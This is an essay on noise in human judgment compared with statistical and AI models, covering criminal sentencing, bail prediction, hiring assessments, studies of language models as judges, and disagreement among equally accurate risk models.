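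The reviewer suspects that some predictive judgments have the same problem. The book reports that two psychiatrists who independently assessed 426 hospital patients agreed on the diagnosis only half the time. Kahneman and colleagues class diagnosis as prediction, which implies that at least one psychiatrist was wrong about every patient they disagreed on. If some of those patients had no single correct diagnosis, making psychiatrists agree could harm those patients.

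### Unequal treatment without a right answer

Kahneman and colleagues object to noise in evaluative judgments because it is unfair. They take up the complaint of Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York whose 1973 book *Criminal Sentences* denounced the "arbitrary cruelties" of the system he worked in.

Suppose two people with the same record commit the same kind of robbery, and any sentence from 4 to 8 years is defensible. One gets 4 years and the other gets 8. Neither sentence is an error, but the second robber can still object that the extra four years came only from being assigned a different judge. This objection is about the difference between the two sentences, so it doesn't depend on knowing the right one. It requires agreement only that the choice of judge is irrelevant, and people who would never agree on the right sentence can usually agree on that.

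The argument that differences between judges are errors applies where judges are supposed to be interchangeable and cases reach them more or less by chance. Even then, Kahneman and colleagues accept some disagreement, and they admit that how much to accept is itself a judgment. They also object to inconsistent decisions because people expect a decision to express the institution's values. If one person with depression gets disability benefits and another with the same condition gets nothing, the benefits office appears to have no values of its own.

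This is a reason to want less noise, but a weaker one than the error equation gives for predictions. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* objects that defining noise as unwanted variation avoids the question of what makes variation undesirable, and asks why lenient judges, and not average ones, should be considered noisy. That question is mistaken about the measurement, because level noise counts harsh and lenient judges alike, by their distance from the average. But an organisation that removes the noise has to choose a level, and the fairness argument doesn't help it choose, because giving both robbers 4 years, 8 years or 20 years would be equally fair by that standard.

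### Consistent injustice, private insight and differing values

Suppose two thieves each deserve 1 year in prison. A noisy court sentences one to 1 year and the other to 5, while a consistent court sentences both to 5. The consistent court treats like cases alike, but hardly anyone would call it an improvement, because it makes one thief worse off and the other no better off.

The usual reply is that equal treatment is only one requirement of justice, and that harshness is a separate fault with its own remedy. This has some merit, because a uniform fault is easier to fight than a scattered one. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court argued in 1949 that officials who must impose a rule on everybody face political resistance that they can escape by applying it to only a few people. But this protection is weakest for people with little political influence, such as convicted offenders.

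Another objection is that a judge who departs from the others may have seen something relevant, such as real remorse, that makes the case different. A noise audit rules out much of this because every judge reads identical material. In the 1981 study, a defendant's manner could not have influenced the judges, who saw only descriptions on cards. In working courts, random assignment makes judges' caseloads similar on average. One asylum judge may meet an unusually deserving applicant, but chance will not send nearly all the deserving applicants to one judge and nearly all the others to another. This answers the objection for large differences between judges' averages. It does not show that any particular departure was mistaken, and a rule that forbids departures also forbids justified ones.

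The hardest objection to answer is that judges may differ because they hold different values. A judge who thinks prison is mainly for protecting the public may release an offender whom a judge concerned with retribution would lock up for ten years. Both views are respectable. Kahneman and colleagues would reply that the defendant should face the system's values and not one judge's, and a defendant who did not choose the judge has good reason to agree. But the reply assumes that the system has settled its values. US federal law requires judges to consider punishment, deterrence, public protection and rehabilitation, but doesn't rank them. Averaging the judges' sentences doesn't rank them either. If half the judges would give an offender probation and half would give ten years, the average is five years, a sentence that none of them may be willing to defend.

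### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2026), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, compared language models with judges on cases where the law may conflict with other considerations. They reused an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges, and later 91 law students, decided an appeal adapted from a real case at the Yugoslav war-crimes tribunal. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it.

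The experiment varied two things. Half the participants received a precedent that supported the conviction and half received one that supported reversing it. Separately, the defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. Remorse after the war has no obvious bearing on the legal question. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 25 times on each of the four combinations. The differences they report between the groups imply these rates, give or take a point:

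| Decisions upholding the conviction | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The judges responded to the defendant's character and, if anything, went against the precedent. GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the character. Legal scholars call the judges' style realism and the other formalism. GPT-4o was not strictly formalist, since it upheld three quarters of the convictions that the precedent weighed against. Posner and Saran suspect it has a general tendency to affirm. The judges' figures are rough, because each of the four combinations of character and precedent had only about eight judges.

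Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges take sympathy into account, but this did not produce a sympathy effect. They also told it to reason as a legal realist in the case where the defendant was sympathetic but precedent supported the conviction. It upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons for the rule. They suggest that language models learn the official account of judging from published opinions, which leave out what actually moves judges. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

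They write that no objective standard exists for deciding whether the model or the judges did better, and they take the model's resemblance to law students as a sign that it did worse. Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because resembling students is a fault only where experience has improved the judges. Students and judges presumably agree about many things that students get right. Favouring a remorseful general when the question is what "aiding" means is not clearly an improvement. Some of the variation among the judges was also error. Three of the 31 wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it, a mismatch that Posner and Saran never found in GPT-4o's decisions. The judges had only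 an hour, however.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

One criticism of the war-crimes study was that few judges see such a case. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), also by Posner and Saran, therefore uses a routine one, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a crash while a friend is driving, and a court values the pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The crash happened in one state and both friends lived in the other, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

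Which state's law applies to an accident depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that judges apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends in the case lived. They made eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, 25 times on each version. It gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

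The 52% is the judges' raw score, and the judges were unevenly spread over the eight versions. Weighting the versions equally, as in the GPT-5 runs, raises the score to 61%. With this weighting, the judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45%. Sympathy for one party made no significant difference, but the cap seems to have mattered. The judges applied Kansas law, which included the cap, in 31% of cases, though it was the legally correct choice in 46%.

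Posner and Saran give three readings of these departures. Some judges probably just misread where the injured passenger lived. Others may have legitimately used a loose standard. One judge cited the car rental, the accident and all the medical treatment as reasons for choosing Kansas law, and Posner and Saran are not sure that this was wrong. Still others may have thought it unjust to take half a million dollars from a badly injured person. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part, because it violated the right to a jury trial. On a realist view, judges who resist a bad rule help the law to change, while a model that always applies the rule does not.

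GPT-5's margin over the judges therefore depends on the version. Under the Wyoming rule, the right answer is hard to dispute, and the judges missed it in nearly a quarter of cases. Under the South Dakota standard, part of the gap reflects the researchers' own reading of the law. Posner and Saran leave open whether the models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

They also tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, which followed the South Dakota standard in every run and the Wyoming rule in none. It apparently applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the court. A noise audit would have missed this, because the model made the same error in every Wyoming case.

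Some legal questions can be turned into predictions with a known answer. When a contract doesn't cover an event, a court may have to supply the missing term. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a term that the parties to a real contract had agreed and asked readers to infer it from the rest. Lawyers chose correctly 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual, still ahead of every human group. This is good evidence about what parties meant, but it does not extend to what a robber deserves, because that question has no known answer to check a prediction against. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the broader hope that language models will make judging more objective.

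### The Sentencing Guidelines

The United States has tried to remove noise from sentencing nationwide by rule, without computers. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984, after a decade of findings like those of the Second Circuit study. The Act abolished federal parole and created the Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. They give each offence a level from 1 to 43 and put each offender in one of six categories by criminal record. A table gives a range of months for each combination. The top of the range may exceed the bottom by no more than 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater. Judges had to sentence within the range unless a case had features that the Commission had not adequately considered.

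The Commission started from average past sentences, estimated from about 10,000 cases, and then changed some of them. It raised punishments for economic crimes because it thought courts had given too many of these offenders probation. The new rules settled the dispute over robbery and fraud that had produced much of the pattern noise in 1981.

The guidelines did reduce the differences between judges. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges with similar caseloads. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In the first years under them, the difference was about 11%, or 3.9 months. These figures measure only level noise, the differences in judges' average severity. Dividing the months by the percentages suggests that the average sentence rose from about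 29 months to about 35.

In 2005 the Supreme Court held in United States v. Booker that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges rather than juries were finding facts that lengthened sentences. The Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges must still consult them but need not follow them. Crystal Yang, a law professor at Harvard, studied almost 400,000 defendants in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) and found that differences between judges had doubled after Booker. Judges appointed after the ruling followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system. Yang also traced part of the disparity to prosecutors, who seemed to decide whether to bring charges carrying a mandatory minimum sentence according to which judge had the case, so binding judges more tightly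 would not remove that part.

In a 2010 survey by the Commission, 75% of judges preferred the advisory guidelines and 3% the earlier mandatory ones. One common complaint was that the mandatory rules had been consistently too harsh. The Commission's 2004 review found that a typical federal offender sentenced in 2002 would serve almost 50 months, compared with just under 25 for one sentenced in 1984. Much of this increase came from the abolition of parole and the minimum sentences that Congress set for drug offences. A commission could also have written equally consistent guidelines with shorter sentences.

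Crack cocaine is the clearest case of a harsh rule that every judge had to apply. In 1986 Congress set the same five-year minimum for 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the Commission built this 100 to 1 ratio into the guidelines. More than four in five federal crack defendants were Black. By 1995 the Commission had concluded that the ratio was unjustified and proposed treating the two drugs equally, but Congress rejected the change. The political resistance Jackson described did not produce a new law until 2010, when Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1. Before then, in Kimbrough v. United States (2007), the Supreme Court had allowed judges to give shorter sentences because they disagreed with the ratio. Only some judges did, so similar crack offenders could receive different sentences depending on the judge. Sentencing became noisier, but the judges who departed from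 the ratio were moving towards what the Commission had recommended.

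## Why a consistent formula can beat the judges it copies

A formula that copies a judge is fitted to the judge's past decisions, not to how the cases turned out. It reproduces the judge's mistaken beliefs and leaves out whatever the judge notices beyond the recorded facts. It still tends to be more accurate than the judge, because it applies the judge's habits the same way every time. This is the strongest evidence for steps 4 and 6 of the argument, that replacing people with an algorithm removes noise and so reduces error.

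### The lens model

Psychologists analyse this result with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s and Ledyard Tucker turned into an equation in 1964. Suppose a psychologist reads the test scores and interview ratings of a hundred applicants and predicts how well each will do the job. A year later, supervisors rate their work. The psychologist's accuracy is the correlation between the predictions and the supervisors' ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The equation is:

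accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

A researcher finds the terms by fitting two weighted formulas to the applicants' scores. The "outcome formula" predicts the supervisors' ratings as closely as possible, and the "judge formula" predicts the psychologist's judgments.

- Re is the correlation between the outcome formula's predictions and the actual ratings. It measures how predictable job performance is from these scores.
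- Rs is the correlation between the judge formula's predictions and the psychologist's actual judgments. It measures consistency, and it equals 1 if the psychologist weights the scores identically for every applicant.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the psychologist gives the scores roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the psychologist's departures from the judge formula and the ratings' departures from the outcome formula. It is positive if the psychologist tends to break habits in the right cases.

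If G is 0.9, Re and Rs are both 0.7, and C is 0, the psychologist's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.44. If the judge formula makes the predictions instead, G and Re stay the same but Rs rises to 1, which raises accuracy to 0.63. The outcome formula, which also has the right weights, has an accuracy of 0.70. The psychologist falls 0.26 short of this best formula, and 0.19 of that comes from inconsistency.

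Correlation ignores the general level of the judgments. Adding ten points to every applicant's rating doesn't change a psychologist's measured accuracy, so the equation can't be used to detect an average bias. Rs is also an imperfect measure of noise. A psychologist who always ignores the interview when the test score is low is perfectly consistent, but Rs falls below 1 because a formula that adds up weighted scores can't reproduce that rule.

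### From Meehl to random weights

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* began this research by reviewing about twenty studies that predicted outcomes such as parole violation and success in training. In all but one, a statistical formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

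Most of these formulas were fitted to actual outcomes, so they could have beaten the judges through better weights, better consistency or both. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg separated the two. Twenty-nine clinicians had used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. The clinicians' average accuracy was 0.28, and the formulas' was 0.31. The gain was small, but it came without outcome data, from weights based only on the clinicians' own judgments.

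Robyn Dawes then showed in 1979 that the weights hardly mattered. On Goldberg's patients, a formula that gave every test score the same weight reached a correlation of 0.34. Among graduate students at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students. A formula that imitated the committee reached 0.25, and one with equal weights reached 0.48. A formula with weights fitted to past students reached only 0.38 on new ones, because fitting to a small sample also fits its chance patterns. *Psychological AI* describes a more recent use of this idea to predict who will fail to appear in court. The method selects a few facts, fits weights to them and then rounds the weights.

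Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, went further and drew the weights at random. They used a consulting firm's records of 847 candidates for management jobs. The firm's psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined the ratings in their heads into an overall judgment. Yu and Kuncel instead combined the same ratings with random weights between 0 and 0.5, and checked the result against supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' work. They did this 10,000 times with one set of weights for all candidates, and 10,000 times with a new set for each candidate.

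| Correlation with later job ratings | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall judgment | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, same for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of consistent random formulas that beat the psychologists | 77% | 100% | 100% |

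At Company B, all 10,000 consistent random formulas beat the psychologists, who did about as well as if they had changed their minds at random about what mattered with each new candidate. At Company A, the psychologists clearly did better than such random changes would predict, and the average random formula only tied with them.

Random positive weights produce scores similar to those from equal weights, which helps explain this result. Even if the seven ratings were uncorrelated, scores from a formula with random weights would typically correlate about 0.87 with the sum of the ratings. If each pair of ratings correlated at 0.4, the figure would be about 0.97. Someone had already made most of the useful decisions by choosing seven qualities that matter and knowing that each counts in a candidate's favour.

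The study is good evidence that people combine information badly. It does not show that the psychologists added nothing, since they produced the seven ratings that every formula used. The source of the inconsistency is also unclear. Between 23 and 30 psychologists worked on each set of candidates, and Yu and Kuncel had too few cases per person to analyse them separately. Some of the inconsistency may have come from differences between psychologists who were each consistent individually. Yu and Kuncel also calculated the best possible weights from the same candidates they tested them on, which makes those weights look better than they should.

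### Bail in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on a much larger scale with the bail model that Sunstein praises. Their data cover 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whom a judge could release or jail before trial. The model combines many small decision trees and learns from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It predicts only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, because that was the only risk New York law told judges to consider. The word "crime" in the study's headline results therefore means failure to appear.

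Comparing the model with the judges is difficult because of what the researchers call the selective labels problem. The data show whether released defendants came to court, but not whether jailed defendants would have. If judges jail young men with gang tattoos, which the data don't record, young men will look safer in the data than they are. A model that recommended releasing all young men would seem to do well only because its failures were never observed.

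Their first way around the problem relies on released defendants, because the data show whether jailing each of them would have prevented a failure to appear. Cases reached judges roughly at random within each courthouse, and the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more, which cut failures to appear by 9.9%. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated the effect of adding the same 6.6 points by jailing the people the model rated riskiest among those the lenient judges had released. This would have cut failures to appear by 20.1%, and the calculation required no guesses about anyone in jail. Only a third of the stricter judges' extra detainees were among the riskiest 12% of defendants.

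The larger and better-known gains come from a simulation in which the model decides every case. Outcomes were missing for jailed defendants, so the researchers assumed they would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released. The published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), reports that the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

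The assumption about jailed defendants favours the model, so the researchers also tried the opposite extreme, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. About 58% of the first gain and 44% of the second remained, leaving reductions of roughly 14% and 19%. Most of the improvement came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes were therefore known. A simpler statistical formula also beat the judges, although the gains from the trees were 25% larger. In a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, the equivalent gains were 18.8% and 24.5%.

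A model can also appear to beat judges because it ignores something they care about. Judges might worry more about violence than missed court dates, but the New York model would also have cut rearrests for violent crime by 15%. It did not use race as an input, and the share of jailed defendants who were Black or Hispanic would have stayed about the same (90.1%, against 88.9% under the judges). The researchers could hold that share down with almost no loss in the model's gains. But they warn against extending the result to sentencing, which depends on much more than a prediction. The gains also assume that every judge follows the model, which real judges may not do.

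### How much of the gain comes from removing noise

Kleinberg and colleagues also built a copy of the judges, a model trained to predict who would be released instead of who would fail to appear. It beat the judges too. The comparison with the second most lenient fifth of judges gives a rough way to divide the gain:

| Who chooses the extra detainees | Cut in failures to appear from jailing 6.6 points more | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% cut |
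|---|---|---|
| The judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| The copy of the judges | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The model trained on outcomes | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The copy achieves about a third of the outcome model's improvement over the judges on the first measure and half on the second, which suggests that a third to a half of the gain comes from consistency alone. Copies of single judges with at least 5,000 cases each also did better than actual judges, so the copy's advantage doesn't seem to come only from averaging the opinions of many judges.

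The estimate could be too low because the comparison holds the rate of jailing fixed, which leaves out most level noise. In the same data, the strictest fifth of judges released about 61% of defendants and the most lenient fifth about 83%, so a shared standard would remove a large difference in treatment that doesn't appear in the table. The estimate could also be too high because the copy drops every reaction to things the data don't record, including consistent reactions. In his piece for the Blog of the APA, Sunstein reports later work by two of the bail researchers showing that judges are more likely to release defendants whose mugshots look well-groomed or "heavy-faced". If all judges have this tendency, it is shared case error, and the copy removes some of it along with the noise.

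The remaining half to two thirds of the gain comes from correcting mistakes the judges share, since the copy reproduces them. The best known is Current Offense Bias, giving too much weight to the current charge. Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, calls this a cousin of availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A judge has the charge at hand during the hearing, while an old record of missed court dates is easier to overlook.

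Some judges may not make such mistakes. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) defines a systematic prediction mistake as misjudging the risk of groups of defendants with certain recorded characteristics, rather than having a preference about who should face bail. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes about risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, and the true share could be much higher.

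This result partly supports the six-step argument. Removing noise does reduce error here, even with the judges' biases left in place, as step 6 requires. But most of the improvement depends on having outcomes to learn from, which sentencing courts lack.

### Copies of individual judges

More recent work has modeled judges individually. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 cases in which 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no cash up front. For 17 of the 21, a decision tree with at most five levels of questions reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. That figure overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers had first excluded the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree could explain.

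In pairs of similar cases, a magistrate gave the same answer 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The models of two magistrates gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. Replacing each magistrate with a personal copy would therefore remove the 24% mismatch within one magistrate's work but leave 21 formulas that often contradict each other. Some of that 24% may reflect real differences between the cases. Goldberg's method removes occasion noise, but to remove stable pattern noise as well, a court has to choose one formula for everybody.

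Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, found the same kind of lasting difference in France, using 18,937 appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider in these cases but does not rank them. Models trained on a single judge's rulings predicted that judge better than a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The best single-judge model scored 92.85% on F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, against 82.63% for the general model. The patterns did not transfer from one judge to another. The models predict judges' decisions but can't show whether those decisions were good for the child.

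### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas, which is that people can notice rare, decisive facts that nobody thought to include. Suppose a formula predicts based on years of habit that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will make a better prediction.

In the lens model, this ability is C. The psychologist in the worked example would need a C of about 0.37 to match the copy, so departures from habit would have to be right fairly often. Yu and Kuncel report that lens model studies usually find very little of this extra knowledge, and they give two reasons. Broken legs are rare by definition, while ordinary error can occur in every case. People also see broken legs where there are none, because a striking detail makes a good story. In Kleinberg and colleagues' study, judges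 likewise did worse on average when they departed from the model that copied them.

The Harris County study complicates this reply. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the cases that no tree could explain, and every one had an identifiable cause. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two contradictory boxes ticked. In others the magistrate knew of charges in another county, or had heard how violent an assault was, which the charge alone doesn't reveal. They call all of this noise, but a magistrate who treats a worse assault more severely is not noisy in Kahneman's sense. Relevant facts outside the data seem fairly common at bail hearings.

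Having a reason doesn't mean a judge predicts better, though, and the study has no data on what the defendants did next. The New York results suggest that judges' reasons usually mislead them, but this may not be true of every judge. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that in another US city, where judges could see an algorithm's scores, only a small fraction of them outperformed it. The objection is therefore a reasonable defence of some judges, but a weak one of judges in general. It is also a good reason to record the severity of an assault, so that a formula could use it too.

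### How little anyone can predict

A formula can beat judges and still predict badly. The New York model ranks a defendant who will miss court as riskier than one who won't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Of the released defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, 56.3% failed to appear, so more than four in ten came to court as required.

COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, did little better than people recruited online at predicting whether defendants would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 of these people short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS draws on more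 than 130 variables.

In the lens model this limit is Re, and consistency does not raise it. With an Re of 0.7, even a perfectly consistent formula with perfect weights explains only about half of the variation in outcomes (0.7² = 0.49). In Yu and Kuncel's data, the best possible weights explained between 6% and 16% of the variation in job ratings. Part of the unexplained variation there is probably noise in the supervisors' ratings, which are themselves judgments.

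More data would help in some cases, but in others the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. Sunstein cites an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, in which about 14,000 visitors to a website could download 48 unknown songs. Half of the visitors chose on their own. The other half were split at random into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. The songs most popular with people choosing alone rarely did very badly, but most of the others could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on what the first few visitors happened to pick. No formula based on the song alone could have predicted both results.

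## Whether algorithms give the same answer every time

Step 3 of the argument is that an algorithm gives the same output for the same input. A weighted formula does so by construction, and Sunstein states flatly that "Algorithms eliminate noise". But people have to enter the facts of each case into a formula, and developers have to build a trained model, choose it over the alternatives and later update it. Some models also draw random numbers every time they run. Any of these can lead to different results for two identical cases.

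Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts that Sunstein's position largely holds in theory, but challenges the claim about noise by pointing to measurement error and to non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input.

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* argues that trained models, unlike written rules, are not free of noise. A program that writes knock-knock jokes by putting names and punchlines from a list into a template does only what its programmer specified. A trained model learns its rules from examples and can pick up accidents of the sample along with the real patterns, which statisticians call overfitting. If the examples are human judgments, those accidents include the noise in the judgments. For example, if the last three loan applicants from one village all happened to get an unusually harsh loan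 officer, a model trained on those decisions may learn to refuse people from that village.

The notice allows for the reply that a frozen model, one its developers have stopped changing, will refuse them every time. The officer's noise has become shared case error, so this objection is a good reason to doubt step 5, about bias, but it doesn't undermine step 3. The notice also accepts that a trained model can ignore causes of occasion noise such as the weather, because case files usually don't mention them.

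### Noise in the inputs

A consistent formula passes on any inconsistency in its inputs. Suppose a prison calculates a risk score as a weighted sum of three staff ratings, with weights of 1, 2 and 2. If each rating has noise of 1 point, and the three ratings vary independently, the squared noise of the score is 1² + 2² + 2² = 9. The score has noise of 3 points even though the formula adds none, and a prisoner near a cut-off could score above or below it depending on who filled in the form. The formulas that beat the psychologists in Yu and Kuncel's study also relied on ratings that psychologists had given.

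An algorithm's answer can also depend on the date of the assessment. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, describe RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. It uses 43 facts, of which 20 are fixed, such as the age at which the prisoner's criminal activity began, and 23 can change, such as level of education. Staff are supposed to repeat the assessment every six months, but the gaps are usually longer, and the last assessment typically takes place six to nine months before release. Two prisoners who are alike on the day they leave can have different scores because staff assessed one of them earlier.

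The outcomes that a model learns from can also be noisy. Under RisCanvi, people count as reoffenders if they go back to prison to serve a new sentence within five years. Returning to prison is not enough on its own, because courts are slow and some people return for a crime they committed before their first term. Staff apply these rules by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a program and corrected it against samples that researchers at Catalonia's Department of Justice had checked, until its results matched theirs exactly. Step 3 works as described for tasks like this because the rules, though complicated, determine the answer.

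### Equally accurate models that disagree

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts the choices developers make while building a model into three kinds. Developers make intentional choices to get a known effect, such as using a simpler model so that people can understand it. They make conventional choices out of habit, such as using a popular type of model without checking that it suits the task. Arbitrary choices have no predictable effect on the result. The usual example is the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for the random steps in training. Changing the seed can produce a different model from the same data.

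Often many models that predict the same outcome are about equally accurate. Researchers call them the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of one crime. When models in this set give different answers about the same person, this is called predictive multiplicity. It happens because the recorded facts don't fully determine what people will do, and because any sample of past cases is limited.

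Accuracy alone doesn't show how much two models disagree. If each model is wrong about 30 people out of 100, they agree on everybody if those are the same 30 people, and disagree on 60 if the two groups have no one in common.

In 2024, Cooper and colleagues proposed measuring this disagreement with self-consistency, the probability that two models agree about a person when developers train them in the same way on different samples of the same size. Singh and Castillo adapt the measure to any fixed set of models by taking the share of pairs that agree. If seven out of ten models rate a prisoner low-risk and three rate the prisoner high-risk, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so self-consistency is 24/45, or 53%.

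### Prison releases in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo applied this measure to 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. They built scoring systems with whole-number weights and never let a worse answer on any fact lower the score. They also required similar error rates across age, sex and nationality groups. Ten searches with different seeds produced 78 models whose training error was within one percentage point of the best model found.

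They then tested the models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off between low and high risk. The models agreed this much even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts.

Singh and Castillo also calculated the most the models could have disagreed. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. If 78 models are each wrong about a third of the time, roughly the error rate of such models in the test, the worst case is that 26 of them are wrong about each person. Then 26 × 52 = 1,352 of the 3,003 pairs disagree, and self-consistency is 55%.

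The actual figure of 91% is much higher because the models largely make the same mistakes. A prisoner's prediction therefore depends less on which model is chosen, but this doesn't make it accurate, since all 78 models can misjudge the same prisoner. The figure may also overstate how much trained models agree in general. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements on weights and error rates narrowed the set, while earlier studies restricted it only by accuracy. All 78 models also learned from the same releases, whereas the measure of Cooper and colleagues varies the training sample as well, which would probably lower the agreement.

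When the models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. They justify this by the legal principle that doubtful cases should be decided in the defendant's favour. Spanish law already requires a "probability judgment" before conditional release, so they regard some doubt as inherent in the assessment.

In the 2019 test, a typical single model wrongly flagged 43% of the people who stayed out of prison and missed 17% of those who went back. The lowest-risk rule wrongly flagged 28% and missed 31%, which meant about 200 fewer people wrongly flagged and about 77 more missed. The average of the accuracy rates for the two groups barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%, so the rule mainly reduces wrongful flags by missing more reoffenders. Part of its success comes from correcting for training data that overrepresented reoffenders.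 Nobody can count as a non-reoffender until five years have passed, so the most recent training years contained only people who had already reoffended.

The rule removes the arbitrary choice between models, but its result depends on which models are in the pool. Adding another model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it.

### Studies that found more disagreement

Singh and Castillo note that earlier work often reported substantial multiplicity, including on data from COMPAS, the American risk score. More recently, in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks to classify five types of medical image, including X-rays and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main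 experiments, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between the models in each group, with two exceptions.

The share of patients for whom the models did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. The Catalan study looks less exceptional on this measure, since its models disagreed on roughly 30% of people. The comparison is rough because a set of 78 models has more chances to include one that differs than a set of 50.

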